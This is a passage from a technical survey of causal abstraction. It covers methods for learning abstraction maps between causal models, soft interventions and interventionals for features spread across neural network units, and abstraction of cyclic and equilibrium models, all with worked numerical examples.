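| Training data | Test data | Joint learning | COTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCS without one gap size | LRCS at that gap size | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| The same, plus all converted WMG data | LRCS at that gap size | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LRCS and converted WMG, both without that gap size | LRCS and WMG at that gap size | 1.22 | 0.80 |

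COTA has the lower error in every row, but the first row uses only LRCS data, so no map is involved. The difference there must come from something else, such as the regression or the data processing, and the same thing may explain part of the improvement in the other rows.

### Linear models with a few paired samples

In *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024) consider models with linear equations, related by a map of the form τ(x) = Tᵀx, where T is a matrix. A low-level variable is relevant to a high-level one if the entry of T for that pair is nonzero.

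They prove that two high-level variables cannot share a relevant variable, provided effects do not cancel out. Suppose A = X1 + X3 and B = X2 + X3. Setting (X1, X3) to either (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives A = 1, but B differs by 1 between the two settings. Every strong abstraction between linear models with a linear τ is therefore constructive, which settles Beckers and Halpern's conjecture for this case.

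Their definition has the same problem with unbounded variables as the averages discussed earlier. Taken literally, it would let each high-level variable depend on only one low-level variable. The results are more useful if only interventions on whole groups count.

A further theorem relates the high-level and low-level graphs. If one high-level variable directly causes another, every low-level variable relevant to the cause must have a path to some variable relevant to the effect. If the high-level graph has no path from A to B, the low-level graph has no path from any variable relevant to A to any variable relevant to B. If A and B each have ten relevant variables, the missing high-level path rules out paths between 100 low-level pairs.

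The learning method, Abs-LiNGAM, uses these constraints to find the low-level graph faster. It needs a large set of low-level observations and a small set of paired samples, which record the low-level and high-level values of the same case. It has four steps:

1. Estimate T from the paired samples.
2. Use T to convert the large data set to high-level values, and learn the high-level model from them.
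3. List the low-level paths that the high-level graph rules out.
4. Search for a low-level graph without those paths.

The method requires no interventions, but it needs non-Gaussian noise to identify the direction of causation. With Gaussian noise, observations from a linear model of two variables fit either direction equally well. In Massidda and colleagues' simulations, the constraints substantially reduced the search and the running time compared with DirectLiNGAM, a standard method that searches for the low-level graph directly.

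### Unpaired observations

In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) try to learn the map without the equations, the graphs, interventional data or paired samples. They require only observations from each level and partial knowledge of which variables belong together. In neuroscience, for example, a researcher knows from anatomy which brain regions are grouped in each lobe, but not the weights.

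The semantic embedding principle requires a way to translate a high-level state into a low-level one so that applying τ recovers the high-level state exactly. Applying τ to a low-level state and translating back need not recover that state, because τ discards detail. For linear maps, D'Acunto and colleagues impose the stronger condition that τ(x) = Vᵀx with VᵀV = I, so the columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1. These matrices form the Stiefel manifold, and established methods exist for optimising over it.

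This condition depends on the units of the high-level variables. The sum S = X1 + X2 has the column (1, 1), which has length √2, so the condition rules out S but allows S/√2. D'Acunto and colleagues also test whether a suitable map can exist by checking that the eigenvalues of the high-level covariance matrix lie within the range of the low-level ones. If X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1, both low-level eigenvalues are 1. S has variance 2, so it fails the test until someone rescales it, and the right scale depends on the map, which is still unknown.

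For Gaussian data with mean zero and covariance matrices Σ_L and Σ_H, the algorithm chooses V to minimise

Tr((VᵀΣ_L V)⁻¹ Σ_H) + log det(VᵀΣ_L V).

Up to constants, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two high-level distributions, and it is smallest when VᵀΣ_L V = Σ_H. D'Acunto and colleagues developed three algorithms for this problem and reported good results on synthetic and brain data with different amounts of prior knowledge.

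The objective does not involve interventions, so a perfect score does not show that the map is an abstraction. In a Gaussian form of the difference version, X1 and X2 are independent with variance 1 and Y = X1 − X2 plus independent noise. The rescaled sum (X1 + X2)/√2 is uncorrelated with Y, so a high-level model in which the sum has no effect on Y matches the observations exactly. But this model is wrong about interventions, because setting (X1, X2) to (1, 0) raises the mean of Y to 1. D'Acunto and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the data come from two models related by a true abstraction, and they acknowledge that consistency is guaranteed only if the algorithm finds that abstraction.

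### Changes in the noise

The methods above learn from one distribution over contexts, which may change later. Uniform transformations avoid this problem by requiring consistency for every distribution, but no finite data set can cover them all. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) propose a compromise that considers only a limited set of distributions, which they call environments.

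DIROCA learns a linear map τ from samples of one environment for each model. The user must supply ω, and the models must have additive, independent noise. The method searches for the τ that minimizes the largest error over all environments within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the observed ones, where the error for each environment is an average over interventions. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If the chosen distance is zero, only the observed environments count, as in earlier methods.

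The exact definition by Felekis and colleagues requires consistency for every pairing of a low-level environment with a high-level one. This makes it stricter than suggested by their placing it between exact and uniform transformations. If the set contains two high-level environments that give S different distributions, τ would have to map the same low-level distribution to both, which is impossible. A uniform transformation requires only that some high-level distribution match each low-level one. The approximate version avoids the contradiction, but its worst-case error then includes a mismatch between environments that no map could remove.

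In the paper's experiments, DIROCA was more robust than earlier methods to changes in the noise and to errors in the assumed causal structure or in ω.

### When nobody has a high-level model

Saulus and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the high-level model is also unknown and all the data are low-level. They make it tractable by assuming that low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors. If ten genes all regulate the same ten others, a direct graph has 100 arrows, but passing the influence through one factor takes only 20, ten into the factor and ten out of it. Under this assumption, the matrix of low-level arrows has low Boolean rank, which means that a few such factors can reproduce it.

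The factors become the high-level variables. Saulus and colleagues prove that the model over them is a uniform transformation of the low-level model if each factor is a deterministic function of the low-level variables that affect it. An existing causal discovery algorithm can learn this kind of graph from data. Unlike in a constructive abstraction, a low-level variable can contribute to several factors.

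Different sets of factors can sometimes produce the same low-level graph. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has anchors, low-level variables that affect or respond to that factor alone. The user does not need to know which variables are anchors. The true factors can then be recovered up to simple changes in how they are labeled or measured. Saulus and colleagues ran experiments on simulated systems with a known abstraction and on a neural network trained on arithmetic, where they could assess the learned factors only qualitatively.

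### From one population to another

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to two models with an equal level of detail. For example, a city hospital network might test a therapy that doctors want to use in a rural region. The two populations have the same variables, graph and interventions, but some of the equations differ, and researchers know which ones. Existing theory determines whether one can calculate a particular effect in the target (rural) population from experiments in the source (city) population and observations in the target.

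Felekis and colleagues instead look for one map that turns all the source distributions into the corresponding target distributions. If such a map exists, it gives the answer to every causal question about the target. But we can sometimes calculate a particular effect even if no such map exists. For example, suppose Y is always 0 in the source but copies X in the target, and the map may change only Y, using only Y's value. No such map exists, because it would have to turn 0 into both 0 and 1. If there are no hidden common causes, we could still calculate the effect of X on Y from target observations.

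When no exact map exists, Felekis and colleagues' method, TraCA, finds an approximate one and uses its error to calculate an interval for the target effect. This works even without target data, or when a hidden common cause makes the exact effect impossible to calculate. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true value only if the target lies within an assumed distance of the source. In tests on synthetic and ecological data, the intervals contained the true value when this distance was large enough to cover the actual difference. Someone without target data would have to choose the distance by judgement. Stating in advance the direction in which an equation is likely to differ made the intervals several times narrower.

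### Prior knowledge and identifiability

The methods differ greatly in the information they require.

| Method | Knowledge of the models | Pairing of variables | ω | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint learning | Both in full | Supplied | Follows from the value maps | None beyond the models |
| COTA | Both graphs | Not needed | Supplied | Samples from both levels under each intervention |
| Abs-LiNGAM | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | Learned | Follows from τ | Low-level observations and a few paired samples |
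| Semantic embedding | Gaussian data in the version tested | Partly supplied | Not used | Unpaired observations from both levels |
| DIROCA | Additive, independent noise | Not needed | Supplied | Samples from one environment per model |
| Hidden factors | Few factors, with anchors | Learned | Follows from the factors | Low-level only |
| TraCA | Shared graph and a list of the equations that differ | Same variables | Each intervention maps to itself | Source data; target data optional |

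Even complete knowledge of both models may not determine the map. In the copying example, keeping every value and swapping every value both give zero error. Zennaro and colleagues note that a similar rearrangement of gap sizes and coating masses could have a very low error in the battery problem. Such a map might assign measurements taken at a gap of 75 micrometres to a gap of 200 micrometres, which would be misleading when the two groups combine their data. However, the map that Zennaro and colleagues learned matched the gap sizes that the groups had in common.

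Supplying ω removes some of this ambiguity. If ω sends do(X = 0) to do(X = 0), a map that swaps the values of X can no longer have zero error. But τ remains undetermined for states that never occur. If only interventions on X are allowed, the three variables in the copying example always have the same value, so the error does not depend on where τ sends (0, 1, 0). In the battery data, many combinations of coating masses at the two WMG locations never occurred, so the learned map could assign them any value.

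Paired samples are the most direct evidence about τ. If τ is linear and there are n low-level variables, n linearly independent pairs determine τ exactly, without interventions. Unpaired observations are much weaker evidence. In the Gaussian method of D'Acunto and colleagues, V and −V always fit equally well, so the data cannot show whether a high-level variable rises or falls with its low-level parts.

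## Soft interventions, interventionals and features spread over neurons (2023–2025)

Constructive abstraction requires a separate group of low-level variables for each high-level variable. Neural networks often have no such groups, because a network can spread one concept over many units and use the same units for other concepts. Overwriting a unit changes every concept it helps represent, so a hard intervention cannot change one concept without changing the others. In the journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues set out to remove the requirement for separate groups.

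A small network shows the problem. It has two binary inputs, two hidden units and one output:

H1 = X1 + X2, H2 = X1 − X2, O = 1.5·H1 + 0.5·H2.

The output equals 2·X1 + X2, which is the value of the inputs read as a two-digit binary number. The natural high-level model has two features, A = X1 and B = X2, and the output O = 2A + B. Both features depend on both hidden units, since A = (H1 + H2)/2 and B = (H1 − H2)/2.

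On the input (0, 1), the hidden units are (1, −1) and the output is 1. The high-level intervention do(A = 1) should leave B at 1 and raise the output to 3, which requires the hidden units to be (2, 0). Setting only H1 to 2 gives A = 0.5, B = 1.5 and an output of 2.5. Setting both units to (2, 0) gives the right output for this input, but it also fixes B at 1 for all other inputs. No hard intervention on the hidden units sets A and still lets B vary with the input.

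### Soft interventions

*Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended τ-abstraction to soft interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another equation instead of a constant. The new equation may drop inputs but not add any. For example, increasing a network's weights changes how a unit responds without fixing the unit's value.

Beckers and Halpern computed ω by listing the states compatible with an intervention. To do the same for soft interventions, Massidda and colleagues count a state as compatible if the altered variables have values that the new equations can produce. Their preliminary definition, low soft abstraction, requires a surjective map ω with two properties:

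1. τ maps the set of states compatible with i onto the set of states compatible with ω(i).
2. The square commutes for every allowed intervention i in every context.

In their example, the low-level model multiplies two integers, so X1 = U1, X2 = U2 and X3 = X1·X2. The map τ keeps only whether each integer is even. A product is even if at least one factor is, so the high-level equation is Y3 = Y1 OR Y2, where "true" means even. The soft intervention X2 ← 2·U2 doubles the second integer. X2 still varies, but it is always even, so ω maps this soft intervention to the hard intervention do(Y2 = true).

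When the high-level interventions are soft too, ω may no longer be unique. Suppose the second equation is X2 = U2·(X1 + 1) instead. If X1 is odd, X1 + 1 is even, so X1 and X2 are never both odd. Now let a soft intervention replace the product with a sum, X3 ← X1 + X2. Two high-level interventions could match it:

| X1 | X2 | Is X1 + X2 even? | Y3 ← (Y1 = Y2) | Y3 ← (Y1 AND Y2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
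| Even | Even | Yes | True | True |
| Even | Odd | No | False | False |
| Odd | Even | No | False | False |
| Odd | Odd | Yes | True | False |

The last two columns differ only in the last row, which never occurs in any context. Each high-level equation can produce both truth values, so the first property cannot distinguish them either.

### Consistency for every equation

Massidda and colleagues restore uniqueness by testing the equations on all states, including those that never occur. Let F^i(x, u) be the state that results from putting a state x and a context u into all the low-level equations once, with intervention i in place, and let G^ω(i) do the same for the high-level model. Soft abstraction replaces the commuting square with the condition

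τ(F^i(x, u)) = G^ω(i)(τ(x), τ_U(u)) for every state x and every context u.

In the parity example, take x = (1, 1, 1) and u = (1, 1). The low-level equations give (1, 2, 2), whose parities are odd, even, even. The equation Y3 ← (Y1 = Y2) also makes the third value even, because Y1 and Y2 are both odd in x. The equation Y3 ← (Y1 AND Y2) makes the third value odd, so this equation fails.

This condition also closes a loophole in earlier definitions. The difference version of the test case now fails whenever the modeller's list includes an intervention that does not set Y, while the sum version passes.

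But for the same reason, the condition rules out high-level models that omit a mediator. In the chain X = U, M = X, Y = M, a model of X and Y leaves out M. Applying the equations once to an arbitrary state sets Y to that state's value of M, which the high-level model does not contain. The model of X and Y is therefore not a soft abstraction, even if nobody ever intervenes on M.

This contradicts Massidda and colleagues' claim that soft abstraction and τ-abstraction are equivalent when all allowed interventions are hard. In their appendix, they prove only that soft abstraction implies τ-abstraction, and the chain is a counterexample to the converse. If the allowed interventions are ∅ and the hard interventions on X and Y, the model with Y = X is a τ-abstraction of the chain.

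### A formula for ω

In a constructive soft abstraction, each high-level variable Y also has its own separate group of low-level variables, Π(Y), and a value map τ_Y for that group. Massidda and colleagues prove that ω must then have an explicit form. A low-level intervention i gives Y the new equation

g_Y(y, u) = τ_Y(F^i_Π(Y)(x, e)),

where x is any low-level state that τ maps to y, and e is any low-level context that τ_U maps to u. To compute the new equation, one picks a low-level state that matches the high-level one, runs the altered equations for Y's group, and translates the result. The proof does not use the fact that the groups are separate, so the formula also holds when they overlap.

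Their example is a circuit that adds two bits. The low-level model computes a carry bit X3 = X1 AND X2 and a last bit X4, which is 1 if exactly one of X1 and X2 is 1. The high-level model has Y3 = Y1 + Y2, and τ computes Y3 as 2·X3 + X4. Suppose someone fixes the last bit at 1. The carry bit still works, so the formula gives

Y3 ← 2·Y1·Y2 + 1.

The result is 3 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. This is a hard intervention on part of a group, which τ-abstraction could not represent. Its high-level counterpart is a soft intervention.

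Removing one of two light bulbs works the same way. Let C be the number of shining bulbs. C still varies under do(B1 = 0), so no hard intervention on C matches it, but the soft intervention C ← U2 does. The high-level model must keep U1 and U2 as separate exogenous variables, because the equation for C could not refer to U2 if the model kept only their sum.

Some interventions on part of a group still have no counterpart. Suppose an intervention makes the adder's last bit copy the carry, X4 ← X1 AND X2. The formula gives Y3 ← 3·Y1·Y2, which is correct for every input. But X4 can still be 0 or 1, and the compatible states leave X3 unrestricted, so τ maps them to all four values of Y3. The new high-level equation produces only 0 and 3, so the definition excludes the intervention because the two sets differ.

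Since ω maps ∅ to ∅, the formula also gives the high-level model's equations from τ and the low-level model. Massidda and colleagues suggest that this could help in learning high-level models by removing the need to search for ω. In the difference version, the formula gives Y = 1 at S = 1 if one picks the state with X1 = 1, and Y = −1 if one picks the state with X2 = 1. Because the result depends on which state one picks, no soft abstraction exists for that τ.

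### Interventionals

In the network at the start of this section, a soft intervention can set a single feature. Replacing the equations of the hidden units with H1 ← 1 + X2 and H2 ← 1 − X2 sets A to 1 and leaves B equal to X2. Replacing them with H1 ← X1 and H2 ← X1 sets B to 0 and leaves A equal to X1.

Combining them is difficult. On the input (0, 1), setting A to 1 and then B to 0 should give A = 1, B = 0 and an output of 2. But the second intervention replaces both equations, which undoes the first, so A returns to 0 and the output is 0.

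Geiger and colleagues solve this with interventionals. An interventional takes the old equations of some variables and returns new ones, so the new equations can reuse whatever the old ones computed. If F1 and F2 are the current equations of the hidden units, the interventional that sets A to a is

H1 ← a + (F1 − F2)/2, H2 ← a − (F1 − F2)/2.

The term (F1 − F2)/2 is the current value of B, so the interventional preserves it. Setting B to b works the same way, with H1 ← (F1 + F2)/2 + b and H2 ← (F1 + F2)/2 − b. Setting A to 1 and B to 0, in either order, now makes both hidden units 1 and the output 2.

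Soft interventions are the interventionals whose new equations don't depend on the old ones, and hard interventions are the soft interventions whose new equations are constants. Without further limits, interventionals are far too general, because those that act on all the variables include every function from models to models with the same variables.

Geiger and colleagues give an example in which X is a digit with the default value 0, and Y is true if X is greater than 5. One interventional negates Y's equation and gives X the equation "6 if Y is true, otherwise 0". The new model has no solution, because if Y is true, X is 6, which makes Y false, and if Y is false, X is 0, which makes Y true. Applying the same interventional again gives a model with two solutions.

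### Two laws of hard interventions

To find out which interventionals act like ordinary interventions, Geiger and colleagues identify two laws that hard interventions on single variables obey:

- **Different variables:** the order does not matter. Setting X and then Y is the same as setting Y and then X.
- **The same variable:** the last change wins. Setting X to 1 and then to 2 is the same as setting it to 2.

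An intervention algebra is a set of operations, with a rule for composing them, that has exactly the same structure as the hard interventions on some set of variables. Those variables need not be the model's original ones.

The two laws are enough to characterise this structure. Geiger and colleagues prove that any collection of basic operations, sorted into classes, generates an intervention algebra if operations from different classes satisfy the first law and operations from the same class satisfy the second. Each class acts as a variable, and each operation in it as a value of that variable.

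The proof reduces every sequence of operations to a standard form by deleting each operation that a later one from the same class overrides, then sorting the rest into a fixed order of classes. For example, "X to 1, Y to 2, X to 3" becomes "X to 3, Y to 2". Two sequences are equal under the laws exactly when they have the same standard form, and each standard form corresponds to one hard intervention.

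Soft interventions on single variables also obey both laws, so any set of them generates an intervention algebra. The new variable here records which equation X has, and its values are the available replacement equations.

Interventionals can break the second law. Suppose X is binary and an interventional replaces its old equation F with 1 − F. Doing this twice restores the original equation, but doing it once does not. Adding 1 to a variable's old output also breaks the law, because doing it twice adds 2. Neither operation sets anything to a value, so neither can act as a hard intervention on some other variable.

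### Fixing one digit of a number

Some families of interventionals do form an intervention algebra. Geiger and colleagues consider variables with integer values and interventionals that fix one decimal digit. Counting digits from the right, with the units digit as digit 0, the interventional that sets digit p to q replaces the old equation F with

F − d·10^p + q·10^p,

where d is the current digit p of F's output. If the old equation gives 472, setting the tens digit to 5 gives 472 − 70 + 50 = 452. Setting the units digit to 0 as well gives 450, in either order. Setting the tens digit to 5 and then to 9 gives 492, as if the first change had never happened.

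Both laws hold, so these interventionals have the same structure as hard interventions on a new set of variables, one for each digit. Fixing the tens digit leaves the other digits to vary as before, whereas a hard intervention on the whole number would fix them all. The features A and B share two units just as the digits share one number, and the interventionals that set A and B obey the same laws.

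### Exact transformations with interventionals

Geiger and colleagues restate the 2017 definition with intervention algebras in place of lists of hard interventions. A model M* is an exact transformation of M under τ and ω if:

1. τ maps states of M to states of M*, and ω maps one intervention algebra to the other. Both maps are surjective, and both may be partial.
2. ω preserves order.
3. For every interventional i for which ω is defined, τ maps the set of solutions of M under i onto the set of solutions of M* under ω(i).

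The order needs a new definition because an interventional does not have to consist of variables and values. Now i ≤ j means that carrying out i after j changes nothing. For hard interventions, this means exactly that j extends i. The third condition compares sets of solutions, so it covers models with no solution or more than one.

### Bijective translation

The simplest way to obtain new variables is to re-describe the same states. A bijective translation uses a map τ that pairs each old state with exactly one new state, so it loses no information. The translated model computes the equations for its new variables in three steps:

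1. Translate the new state back into the old variables.
2. Apply all the old equations once.
3. Translate the result into the new variables.

Every hard intervention on the new variables then has a matching interventional on the old ones. It applies the old equations, translates the result into the new variables, overwrites the chosen ones, and translates back to the old variables. In the small network, this procedure yields the interventionals above when A and B are the new variables.

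Geiger and colleagues prove that a bijective translation τ is always an exact transformation with respect to these interventionals. A state v solves the altered old model if applying the old equations to v, translating, overwriting and translating back returns v. Applying τ to both sides shows that this holds exactly when τ(v) solves the new model under the hard intervention.

The theorem holds for every bijective τ because the procedure constructs the interventionals to fit, and some of them are strange. In the unheated house from the discussion of grue-like variables, suppose the outdoor temperature is 20 degrees and the indoor temperature is 5 degrees higher. The new variables are the outdoor temperature T and the difference D, indoor minus outdoor. The three steps turn a new state (T, D) into the old state (T, T + D), then into (20, T + 5), then into (20, T − 15). The translated equation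 is therefore D = T − 15, which gives the correct difference of 5 when T is 20.

Under do(T = 30), however, the translated model gives a difference of 15 and an indoor temperature of 45, while the original model gives an indoor temperature of 35. The theorem still holds because the interventional that matches do(T = 30) does more than set the outdoor temperature. It also changes the old equation for the indoor temperature from "outdoors plus 5" to "outdoors plus 15".

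The problem arises because D mixes a cause with its own effect. It does not arise when τ mixes only units in the same layer of a network, because none of these units is an input to another.

### A rotation by 20 degrees

The example that Geiger and colleagues use mixes units in this safe way. A network computes whether two binary inputs are both 1, and stores them in two hidden units after rotating them by 20 degrees:

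```
[Y1  Y2] = [X1  X2] · | cos 20°   -sin 20° |
                      | sin 20°    cos 20° |
```

The output unit Z is 1 if

(sin 20° + cos 20°)·Y1 + (cos 20° − sin 20°)·Y2 = 2,

and 0 otherwise. The left side undoes the rotation and adds the inputs, so it equals X1 + X2.

The translation τ leaves the inputs and the output alone and rotates the hidden units back, which gives two new variables V1 and V2:

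```
[V1  V2] = [Y1  Y2] · |  cos 20°   sin 20° |
                      | -sin 20°   cos 20° |
```

In the translated model, V1 simply equals X1 and V2 equals X2, and Z is 1 if they add up to 2.

A hard intervention on one hidden variable has different effects in the two descriptions. On the input (0, 1), the original hidden units are about (0.34, 0.94). Setting the first translated variable to 1 makes both translated variables 1, which corresponds to original values of about (1.28, 0.60), and the output becomes 1. Overwriting only the original Y1 with 1.28 changes both translated variables, to about 0.88 and 1.32. Their sum is then about 2.20 instead of 2, so the output stays at 0.

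### Translate, then group

Exact transformations compose, so Geiger and colleagues can handle overlapping features in two stages. They first translate the network bijectively into variables that separate the features. They then look for a constructive abstraction of the translated network, which groups the new variables and leaves out those that the algorithm does not need. These groups do not overlap, even if every feature depends on every unit in the original network.

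Experimenters test the result with distributed interchange interventions. The experimenter translates both sets of activations, copies one feature instead of a unit as in an ordinary interchange intervention, and translates back before computing the output. In the small network, suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). If the experimenter copies A, the high-level model predicts A = 1, B = 1 and an output of 3.

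| Copied from source to base | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, −1) | 1 |
| H1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| H2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| H1 and H2 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Feature A | (2, 0) | 3 |

None of the ordinary interchange interventions gives the predicted output. H1 has the same value for both inputs, so copying it has no effect, and copying H2 changes both features.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which translation separates the features. Distributed alignment search, a method from a 2023 paper by Geiger and others, learns linear subspaces of a network's activations to use as features.

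### Three operations

The grouping stage uses an alignment, which Geiger and colleagues split into three simpler operations:

1. **Marginalisation** drops the variables that belong to no group.
2. **Variable merge** turns each remaining group into a single variable, whose values are all the combinations of its members' values.
3. **Value merge** maps several values of a variable to one.

They prove that suitable versions of these operations, applied in this order, reproduce any alignment. In the sum version of the test case, marginalisation drops nothing, variable merge turns X1 and X2 into one variable with values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and value merge combines (0, 1) and (1, 0) into S = 1. They also use these steps to split the network that computes the larger of two numbers.

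The proof concerns the alignments, not the models, so it doesn't guarantee that each operation yields an abstraction. In an acyclic model, dropping a variable and merging variables always do if interventions may set only whole groups. Dropping a variable works by substitution, as in the 2017 theorem, and merging variables changes only the notation for the state.

Only value merge can fail, because it may combine values with different effects. The difference version goes through the same three operations as the sum version but fails at the last one, value merge.

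Geiger and colleagues connect value merge to an example by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson colour makes the bird peck would be misleading, since the bird would also peck at scarlet. Merging the shades of red into one value discards only differences that don't affect the bird's behaviour. Computer scientists do something similar in abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs, when each high-level variable simplifies the values of one low-level variable.

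### When the translated model is wrong

A bijective translation produces a new model automatically, and Geiger and colleagues try in their preprint to do the same for alignments that lose information. In their method, called constructive translation, the equation for a high-level variable X takes a high-level state and returns X's current value if some matching low-level state satisfies the low-level equations for X's group, with all other variables held at their values in that low-level state. Otherwise it returns a different value, so the high-level state is not a solution.

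Geiger and colleagues give an example in which this does not produce an abstraction. The low-level model has X = 0 and Y = X + 2, where X can be 0 or 1 and Y can be 2 or 3. Its only solution is X = 0, Y = 2. The high-level variable Z is True for both values of X, and W is a copy of Y. The translated model should therefore have only the solution (True, 2), but it also has (True, 3).

The extra solution appears because the two checks use different low-level states, and no single low-level state passes both. For (True, 3), the check for Z passes with X = 0, the value X's equation gives. The check for W passes with X = 1, since 1 + 2 = 3.

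No high-level model can work with this alignment, because do(X = 0) and do(X = 1) both become do(Z = True), but one makes Y equal to 2 and the other makes it 3. The preprint leaves the general conditions for success to future work. The journal version drops constructive translation and defines the three operations on alignments alone.

### Limits on the translation

The definition of a bijective translation does not require τ to be a rotation or even linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that when τ is unrestricted, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, which makes the relation uninformative. Most interpretability researchers use linear maps because they hypothesize that networks encode features linearly.

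According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the choice between linear and non-linear maps is tied to which interventionals should count as evidence for an abstraction. As of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, but researchers had found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

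## Abstraction with cycles and equilibria

Most definitions of abstraction compare the results of interventions, so they require each intervention to have a definite result. This always holds in an acyclic model with finitely many variables. If variables depend on each other in a loop, the equations may have no solution, one solution or many. Causal spaces avoid this problem by specifying the distributions directly, instead of deriving them from equations as an SCM does.

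### When a loop has exactly one solution

Take three real-valued variables with the equations

X = Y, Y = X + Z − 1, Z = X.

The first two equations can both hold only if Z = 1, and the third then makes X and Y equal to 1 too, so there is exactly one solution. The intervention do(Z = 1) removes the third equation and leaves X = Y and Y = X, which have infinitely many solutions. After do(Z = 2), the remaining equations are X = Y and Y = X + 1, which have no solution. An intervention can also create a solution. The equations V = W + 1 and W = V have no solution, but do(W = 0) gives V = 1.

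*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions that rule out such surprises. A model is uniquely solvable with respect to a set G of its variables if, except in a set of contexts with probability zero, the equations for G have exactly one solution for every setting of the variables outside G. The set of exceptional contexts must be the same for all settings. In a linear model, the condition holds exactly when the matrix I − B is invertible, where I is the identity matrix and B contains the coefficients with which the variables in G affect each other. In the example, the determinant of I − B is −1 when G contains all three variables, but 0 when G contains only X and Y.

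A model is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. A simple model still has exactly one solution after any hard intervention, because the variables not intervened on form one of these subsets. Finite acyclic models are simple, and so is the earlier cyclic model X = Y/2 + U1, Y = X/2 + U2.

The same condition determines when one can safely drop variables. The 2017 theorem on omitting variables that nobody intervenes on assumes an acyclic model, where one can always substitute the omitted variables' equations into the others. For cyclic models, Bongers and colleagues require the omitted variables' equations to have a unique solution for every input. The smaller model then gives the remaining variables the same interventional distributions and counterfactuals as the original.

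Dropping X and Y from the example fails this test. To eliminate X from the equation Z = X, the other two equations must determine X for each value of Z, but they have no solution for X when Z ≠ 1 and infinitely many when Z = 1. Replacing Z = X with Z = 1 gives the correct result without intervention, but the new model then has a solution under do(Z = 2), while the original has none.

Dropping X alone is allowed, because X = Y gives one value of X for each value of Y. Dropping X leaves Y = Y + Z − 1 and Z = Y, so Y appears in its own equation. Solving for the variable often removes such a self-loop, as when Y = Y/4 + 1 becomes Y = 4/3, but here Y cancels out. Bongers and colleagues therefore allow self-loops in their definition of an SCM.

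### A process and its equilibrium

Rubenstein and colleagues showed how a cyclic model can describe an acyclic process. In their low-level model, n variables change in discrete time steps:

X(t+1) = A·X(t) + E.

X(t) is the vector of values at time t, A is a matrix, and E is noise that stays constant during each run but may differ between runs. A must be a contraction, meaning that multiplying any two vectors by A reduces the distance between them by at least some fixed factor. The allowed interventions hold some variables at constant values for all time. The map τ takes the whole history to its limit, and ω removes the time index, so holding X2(t) at 1 for every t becomes do(Y2 = 1).

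The theorem states that the model with the equations

Yi = (Σ_{j≠i} Aij·Yj + Ei) / (1 − Aii)

is an exact transformation of the process. The proof has three steps:

1. Adding the same noise to two states does not change the distance between them, and holding a variable constant removes any difference in that variable. The process is therefore still a contraction after an intervention, so it converges to a single point from any starting state.
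2. At this point the next state equals the current one, so every variable that nobody holds satisfies Yi = Σ_j Aij·Yj + Ei.
3. Solving for Yi gives the high-level equation. This never involves dividing by zero, because Aii is less than 1 in a contraction.

Suppose each of two variables receives half of the other, and the noise is (1, 0):

X1(t+1) = ½·X2(t) + 1, X2(t+1) = ½·X1(t).

The table follows the process from the starting state (0, 0), and also shows X1 when someone holds X2 at 1.

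| Time | X1 | X2 | X1 with X2 held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 1.5 |
| Limit | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1.5 |

The equilibrium model is Y1 = ½·Y2 + 1 and Y2 = ½·Y1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives Y1 = ¼·Y1 + 1, so the solution is Y1 = 4/3 and Y2 = 2/3. Under do(Y2 = 1), Y1 is 1.5. Both results match the process. The process is acyclic because every value depends only on earlier ones, but in the equilibrium model Y1 and Y2 depend on each other.

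The interventions have to last because Y2 is a long-run value. If an intervention sets X2 to 1 at only one step, the process converges back to (4/3, 2/3), so Y2 is still 2/3. Making Y2 equal to 1 requires keeping X2 at 1. The theorem uses interventions that apply at every step, although ones that start later and never stop would give the same limit.

This gives the equations of a cyclic model a meaning. In an acyclic model, one can read the equations as steps in time, with causes before effects. That reading fails for a loop, where each variable would have to come before the other. But Y1 = ½·Y2 + 1 can mean that Y1 settles at this value while Y2 is constant. Rubenstein and colleagues relate this to an older interpretation, in which a cyclic model describes a process that settles quickly compared with changes in its environment. Nearly decomposable systems involve a similar separation of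 fast and slow changes.

### Limits of the equilibrium theorem

A process can converge without being a contraction, and its equilibrium model may then be wrong about interventions. Consider this process without noise:

X1(t+1) = 1.5·X1(t) − X2(t), X2(t+1) = X1(t) − 0.5·X2(t).

The system converges to (0, 0) from any starting state. But if an intervention holds X2 at 1, X1 moves away from 2 unless it starts there exactly. Starting at 3, for example, it goes to 3.5 and then 4.25. The theorem's formula gives Y1 = 2·Y2 and so predicts that X1 will settle at 2. This prediction fails because only the feedback from X2 kept X1 stable, and the intervention removed it.

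Iwasaki's bathtub fails for another reason. The amount of water at the next step is the current amount plus the inflow minus the outflow, so its coefficient Aii is 1 and the formula would divide by zero. The same happens with any equation that is not self-regulating in Iwasaki's sense.

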